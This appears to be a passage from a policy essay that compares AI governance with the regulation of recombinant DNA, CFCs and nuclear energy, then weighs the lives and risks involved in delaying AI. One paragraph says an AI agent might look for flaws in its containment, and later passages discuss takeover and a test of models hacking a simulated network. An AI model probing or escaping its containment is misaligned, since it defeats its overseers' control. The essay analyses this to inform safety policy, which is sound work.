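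About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. Laboratories could contain an experiment physically, with measures ranging from ordinary good practice to sealed cabinets and airlocks. They could also use bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. One such strain, finished in 1976, couldn't make a component of its cell wall, so it burst unless researchers supplied that component. The participants advised against a few experiments altogether, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens.

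In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into rules for research it funded, and many companies followed them voluntarily. At first the rules were strict enough to delay useful work. A Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to use a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, the British military research centre. Genentech, a competing company, built the gene from chemicals instead, which the rules allowed with much less containment.

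In one test, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which hardly ever became infected. Biologists also found that bacteria usually can't make a working protein from an unedited animal gene. As this evidence came in, the NIH relaxed its rules substantially in 1979 and again in the following years. Human insulin from bacteria reached patients in 1982.

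The precautions delayed the benefits by a few years at most, and no confirmed epidemic has come from this research. But this is weak evidence that containment works against a serious danger, because most of the original experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared.

The rules also addressed only accidents. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then used genetic engineering in a huge secret weapons programme. Publishing research openly could also be dangerous. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile, accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones, and published the result.

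### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) worked very well in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they don't burn, aren't very toxic and hardly react with anything. That stability also lets them drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this theory in 1974.

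The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before anyone had firmly established that CFCs caused the loss.

The first version of the Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century. It also required members to review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. In 1990 the members replaced the halving with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Because they expected to revise the limits, the members didn't need to know in 1987 how deep the cuts would eventually have to be.

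Countries had a strong reason to join the Montreal Protocol because members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members. Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to pay for phasing out CFCs. Only a few dozen companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, supplied about a quarter of the world's total. Once DuPont expected restrictions everywhere, it had good reason to invest in substitutes.

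The main substitutes cooled food and blew foam nearly as well as CFCs. Some broke down lower in the atmosphere, and others contained no chlorine. Electronics companies found they could clean circuit boards with water or avoid the need for cleaning. Members could grant temporary exemptions where no substitute existed, as for asthma inhalers at first.

The separation has worked very well. Countries have eliminated nearly all production of the controlled chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by around 2040. Atmospheric measurements have also exposed cheating. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell quickly after Chinese authorities took action. But some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons,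 are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 countries agreed to reduce those as well.

### The conditions for success and how AI compares

The three histories suggest five conditions that make it easier to keep a technology's benefits without its dangers.

| Condition | Nuclear energy | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | AI in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A physical chokepoint | Strong (uranium and plutonium) | Weak (ordinary laboratory supplies) | Strong (chemical factories) | Strong for training the largest models, weak for copying models |
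| A good substitute | Yes for most research reactors and medical isotopes | Weakened bacteria in place of ordinary ones | Yes for nearly every use | Yes for some single tasks, but not for general ability |
| Few producers | Few suppliers at first | Many laboratories but few funders | A few dozen companies | Few at the frontier, many just behind |
| Visible violations | Tests are visible, preparations often aren't | Mostly invisible | Visible in the air | Data centres are visible, what they compute isn't |
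| Time to learn | Decades | Several years | 13 years from warning to treaty | Months |

Advanced chips are the chokepoint for AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. This supply chain is at least as concentrated as the uranium industry ever was, and proposals to ban superintelligence rely on that concentration. But limits on chips control the training of new models much better than the use of existing ones.

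An AI model is stored as a file, which can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and would download in a little over two hours on a fast home connection. Once thousands of people have copied a model, nobody can remove it the way the United States, Britain and the IAEA removed Venezuela's uranium.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model resembles denaturing nuclear fuel. Both preserve most of the peaceful uses, and someone with enough equipment can reverse both. The scientists who assessed denaturing in 1946 thought it could help only inside a larger system that controlled the equipment for reversing it. Reversing the filtering of an open model takes chips and some biology papers, which are much easier to get than an enrichment plant.

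General AI is also hard to replace with a safer substitute. A refrigerator needs a fluid that boils at the right temperature, and its owner doesn't care which one. People who pay for a general model often want it to handle whatever comes up, which a narrow program by definition can't do. Substitution works better for individual tasks. A drug company that needs protein structures can use AlphaFold, and a hospital can buy a program that only reads scans.

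Governments could also copy the Montreal Protocol's exemptions by requiring narrow AI systems where they are good enough and allowing powerful general ones for problems like Alzheimer's disease. But users of an exempt general model would need close supervision, because the model would keep all its abilities, whereas an exempt inhaler could release only the small amount of CFC inside it.

The trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol are a more promising precedent because they made it costly to stay outside the agreement. A country that fears its rivals will carry on if it holds back needs them to face that kind of pressure to join. Countries that make AI chips, or the machines used to produce them, could refuse to supply anyone outside a safety agreement. This would need support from the United States and China, and it would become less effective as more countries learned to make good chips.

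A large data centre would be hard to hide because it uses so much electricity, but it is hard to tell from satellite images or power readings whether it is running a climate model or a model that hacks. US intelligence had a similar problem with India's CIRUS reactor, which it could see without knowing what India would do with the plutonium.

AI's biggest disadvantage in this comparison is how little time there is to learn. The NIH needed about two and a half years to gather enough evidence for the first major relaxation of its rules. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 180-fold in that time. Tests of a model may then be a poor guide to the models people are using when the results come out, as happened with the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models. Reviews every four years would be far too slow. An agreement on AI would need reviews every few months, and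 someone with authority to change the limits between reviews.

### Objections to the comparisons

Bostrom objected to treating CFCs as a general model. Imperfect rules are enough for CFCs because a little cheating destroys only a little ozone, but he thought they would not be enough for a technology that could end humanity through a single breach. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived several failures because each added one more nuclear state to a world that already had some. One uncontrolled superintelligence might leave nobody alive to correct the mistake. This objection is strong for loss of control and weaker for misuse, where preventing nine attacks out of ten would still save a great many lives.

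Unlike the technologies in these histories, an AI agent might look for flaws in its containment. Uranium does not move on its own, and the weakened bacteria of 1976 could not deliberately repair their missing genes. Matching containment to risk is still a good principle, but containment for AI would have to withstand an intelligent opponent.

The scientists at Asilomar mostly worked at universities and had much less money at stake than AI companies do, so they could postpone an experiment without disappointing investors. Asilomar is therefore better evidence that researchers can agree on rules early than that an industry worth trillions of dollars will follow them.

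The conclusion also depends on which histories are chosen. People remember the Montreal Protocol because it worked, and a similar review of fossil fuels or antibiotics in farming would be less encouraging. Even in nuclear energy, governments gave up one use that they couldn't separate from weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised every member the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, such as digging canals, but countries eventually abandoned the idea and lost little by doing so. They would lose far more by giving up the part of AI that can't be separated from its dangers if that part includes AI's largest benefits.

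The nuclear comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because protective technology can do more against AI misuse than it could against nuclear weapons. The American, British and Canadian leaders who called for international control in 1945 believed there was no adequate defence against atomic bombs. But some defences against AI misuse are practical, because the same model that finds a flaw can help repair it.

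Some of AI's dangers also meet the conditions better than AI does. Companies that make DNA to order are a physical chokepoint for designed viruses. They are far fewer than the people with access to AI models, and regulators can test how well they screen orders by placing suspicious ones. Unlike limits on chips, screening keeps working after someone has copied a model.

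## Slower development and the cost of delay

Screening DNA orders, repairing software and moving to new encryption all take time. If AI advanced more slowly, people could finish more of this work before the most dangerous systems arrived, and would still get those systems' benefits later. The gains and risks would still come from the same systems, but people would be better prepared for the risks. However, some people would die of diseases that faster AI might have cured.

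### Whether the dangers come first

Jones argues that weak links, which slow AI's gains, may also speed up its harms, because an attacker only has to break one. In his February slides, he mentions the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed.

The weak-link formula shows how lopsided this can be. Suppose processing payments makes up 1 percent of the economy's costs and σ is 0.5. An unlimited supply of payment processing would raise output by about 1 percent, but an attack that stopped 99 percent of it would cut output in half for as long as it lasted. (The calculation is the author's own, and it ignores cash.)

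Evidence from late 2026 fits this order in some respects. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, and called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". A few weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. In April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

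The comparison is somewhat unfair because Furman measured AI's effect on a real economy, while the institute measured AI's abilities in a test. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access. Tests of AI's abilities also show impressive benefits, such as proofs of famous conjectures.

Attackers also have weak links, such as the materials and laboratory skill needed to make a virus. Jones's argument is therefore convincing for hacking, which is done almost entirely with software, but much less convincing for biological weapons.

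In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large effects to take decades, however fast the models improve. Companies have to turn a new method into products, then customers have to adopt them, and there are limits on how fast each stage can go. A hospital that buys a program for reading scans has to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures against superintelligence would do more harm than good if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology in this sense.

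The need for purchasing approval probably slows hospitals' adoption of AI. But a criminal doesn't need that approval, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends. Such limits slow the gains more than the dangers, so they are a weak argument against slowing AI development.

### The price of a year

A delay to general AI would lose the most lives if the technology would end all death as soon as people switched it on. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), or 62 million a year, in line with United Nations estimates. If general AI would prevent all these deaths, a year's delay would kill about 0.75 percent of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. Since extinction would kill everyone, the delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points.

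The threshold is lower if AI is very dangerous, because the people who die waiting might have been killed by it anyway. With a 20 percent risk of extinction, they lose only an 80 percent chance of being saved. The delay then breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.6 points, to 19.4 percent.

The table shows what fraction of the risk a year of safety work would have to remove. (This is again the author's own calculation.)

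| Risk of extinction without the delay | If AI would prevent all deaths | If AI would prevent half | If AI would prevent a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 75% | 37% | 7% |
| 5% | 14% | 7% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 7% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Someone who expects AI to end death and puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent should be reluctant to wait, because a one-year delay would have to remove three quarters of that risk to be worthwhile. If they put the risk at 20 percent, even slow progress on safety would justify a delay.

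The calculation counts all deaths equally, though most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose AI would prevent a tenth of deaths and give each person it saved another 15 years, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person. Counting years of life instead of deaths then lowers the threshold from about 0.075 percentage points to 0.03. Including future generations lowers it much further, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while a year's delay would affect them very little.

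The threshold would be higher if it included more of the benefits AI might bring, such as preventing other catastrophes, relieving nonfatal illnesses and making people richer. If AI raised growth from 2 to 10 percent, starting a year late would leave people about 8 percent poorer at every later date. With Jones's values for income and life, counting that loss over 40 years adds about 1 point to the threshold with log utility and 0.3 points with risk aversion of 2.

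Clinical trials change who is harmed by a delay in AI, but they don't much reduce the total harm. If the first cures need five years of trials, launching AI today couldn't save anyone who dies next year. A one-year delay would instead harm the people who die in the sixth year, just before the postponed cures arrive.

The harm attributed to delaying general AI should include only the deaths that narrow systems and today's models can't prevent. By the earlier estimate, a quarter to a half of the reduction in deaths AI could bring depends on stronger general systems. If medical research with the other systems continues during the delay, the delay does less harm, and even the upper bound falls from 0.75 points to between 0.2 and 0.4.

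### Bostrom on when to launch

In 2003, Bostrom argued that even very long delays in technological development could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. He was counting everyone who might ever live. If humanity could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would use up only 1 percent of that time, so it would be worth accepting if it cut the risk of extinction by slightly more than 1 percentage point.

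In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people now alive and reaches a very different answer. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He assumes that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise that average to 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching lengthens the average life as long as the risk of extinction is below 97 percent.

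This calculation of average lifespan is correct, but it is a poor guide to what people should accept. Critics have pointed out that, by the same reasoning, it would be acceptable to kill 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years.

Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. Each year of waiting costs lives, but safety research removes some fraction of the remaining risk. Waiting is worthwhile until

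risk at launch = (m₀ - m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The starting risk affects how long people should wait, but not how much risk they should accept at the end.

Under Bostrom's formula, the best time to wait before launching depends on how much of the remaining risk safety research removes each year. For a starting risk of 20 percent, launching immediately is best if research removes only 1 percent a year, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The best wait is about eight months at 10 percent a year, 2.6 years at 50 percent, and 15 months at 90 percent. Waits are longest when research reduces risk fast enough to justify waiting but too slowly to remove most of it soon.

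Bostrom's death rate makes short delays look too expensive. To give people an average of 40 more years, he assumes that 2.5 percent of them die every year. That would be about 205 million deaths, more than three times the number implied by his own daily figure. In reality, death rates start low and rise as people age. With actual death rates, and safety research removing 10 percent of the risk each year, the eight-month wait becomes roughly ten years. People would launch at a risk of about 7 percent instead of 19. (The author made this estimate with Bostrom's formula, allowing for the ageing of people now alive.)

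The formula also shows why people who agree about the danger might still disagree about timing. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying within a year, and an 80-year-old in a rich country about 5 percent. A one-year delay that cuts the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point would therefore benefit the 20-year-old but not the 80-year-old, unless the 80-year-old cares about a grandchild. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are ill or poor would lose less in a catastrophe and have less time to wait.

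Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) considers the survival of humanity rather than of individuals. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of delay improves the chance of a safe launch by more than the yearly risk from other existential catastrophes. If those risks total 0.1 percent a year, the threshold is about 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.75. Binder worries that people who care mainly about their own survival would launch too early for humanity as a whole.

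A medical breakthrough without superintelligence could also justify a much longer wait. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry no more risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He doubts that AI short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because treatments would still have to pass trials and reach the whole world.

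### Pauses in Jones's model

Jones's models don't include the option of waiting for safer AI. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* adds this option, but counts growth instead of lives saved. It assumes that AI brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. A six-month pause lowers that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, while the economy keeps growing at 2 percent.

In most of Houlden's cases, the pause made people worse off because it postponed the growth. It helped only if people still valued extra income highly as they got richer, and either they cared a lot about the future or the pause brought the larger reduction in risk. At best, it raised the value of the future by 3.27 percent, while the losses were around 0.4 percent.

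Houlden also let society choose how long to pause. In one case the best pause was 5 years, which cut the yearly risk from 1 to 0.6 percent, and in another it was 13 years, which cut it to 0.27 percent. Many other cases seemed to justify no pause. But in August 2025 Houlden reported that an error in the code had produced the best choice among similar ones instead of the best overall. With the error corrected, pausing is optimal in more cases than the original table shows.

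### What the 2026 proposals would delay

All these models assume that time makes AI safer. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that now has 1,386 signatures. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but it doesn't ask for a slowdown yet.

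Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He still expected AI to bring rapid cures, but called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation that includes a waiting period before companies can use a new frontier model to help build the next one.

He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the postponement helped the company move staff to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. This is good evidence that a company can use a delay productively, but nobody knows how much the fixes reduced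 the risk of catastrophe.

Waiting periods for new AI models would delay superintelligence by more than their own length, because each new generation of models would start later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used one model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. Both delays are shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped to gain.

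By the earlier upper-bound calculation, a 126-day delay would cause at most 21 million deaths, and it would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.26 percentage points. A 37-day delay would need to lower the risk by only 0.08 percentage points. These reductions would be easy to achieve if the risk is 20 percent, though a month may not be enough time for even the smaller one.

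Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to a driver lost in fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more measured but also wants a much longer slowdown. Lifland thinks many years of slower progress are necessary to make the risk very small, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an agreement with China.

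Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Much of this disagreement depends on how quickly safety research can succeed. If the research needs another decade, waiting a few months achieves little.

### Rivals, stored-up progress and late pauses

A country that slows down alone may lose its lead. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports Amodei's view that American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Bostrom thinks the least risky kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but a lead of a few months doesn't leave much time for precautions.

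There are two good replies. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, which matters more as AI does more of the research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and less to steal. These replies make a delay of several months look manageable for the United States, though a ten-year delay would still need an agreement with China.

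Progress can also build up during a pause. If companies stop training for a year while computing power doubles (a figure invented for this example) and methods become three times as efficient, their next model could jump to six times the effective computation of their last. People would have no chance to learn from models of intermediate strength. This is why Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers a controlled speed to a halt that ends in a worse position. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would let companies keep training but require them to test each new model for a fixed period before using it.

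Safety researchers may need advanced models to study. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports Amodei's view that calls for a pause in 2023 were premature. He compares studying the safety of that period's models to learning human psychology from bacteria. Bostrom similarly expects safety research to advance fastest after a dangerous system first exists but before its developer deploys it widely. In his model, a few weeks or months of very rapid progress are followed by about a year of fairly fast progress, and then by diminishing returns. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards general AI and pausing briefly before launching it.

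This is a good argument for saving most of the delay until late, but it assumes the developer can contain the system while studying it. A late pause is also the hardest to carry out, because the rewards for breaking it are largest when the system is ready. Amodei's 14-day waiting period has roughly the right timing, since Anthropic's safety staff can use it to study a new model, but it is short even compared with the first of Bostrom's phases.

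Longer government pauses have other dangers. An exemption for national security could push AI research into the military, and a temporary ban could become permanent, and people would never get the cures. Bostrom also warns that the system for enforcing a worldwide pause might help a future dictatorship.

Another way to slow down is to limit AI research while letting people use more of the AI that already exists. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose requiring companies to disclose how they use their computing power and having auditors check those disclosures. They estimate that capping research on new capabilities at 15 percent of that power from January 2027 would delay by about a year the point at which AI rapidly improves itself. In their illustration of a looser limit, a company cuts this research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power and raises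 the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent.

Drug researchers and other customers would get more help from existing models while stronger ones arrived later. But misuse of the existing models would continue, and a company could return its chips to research as soon as the limit ended. Larsen and Dean think the extra year probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to set up a more lasting system of control.
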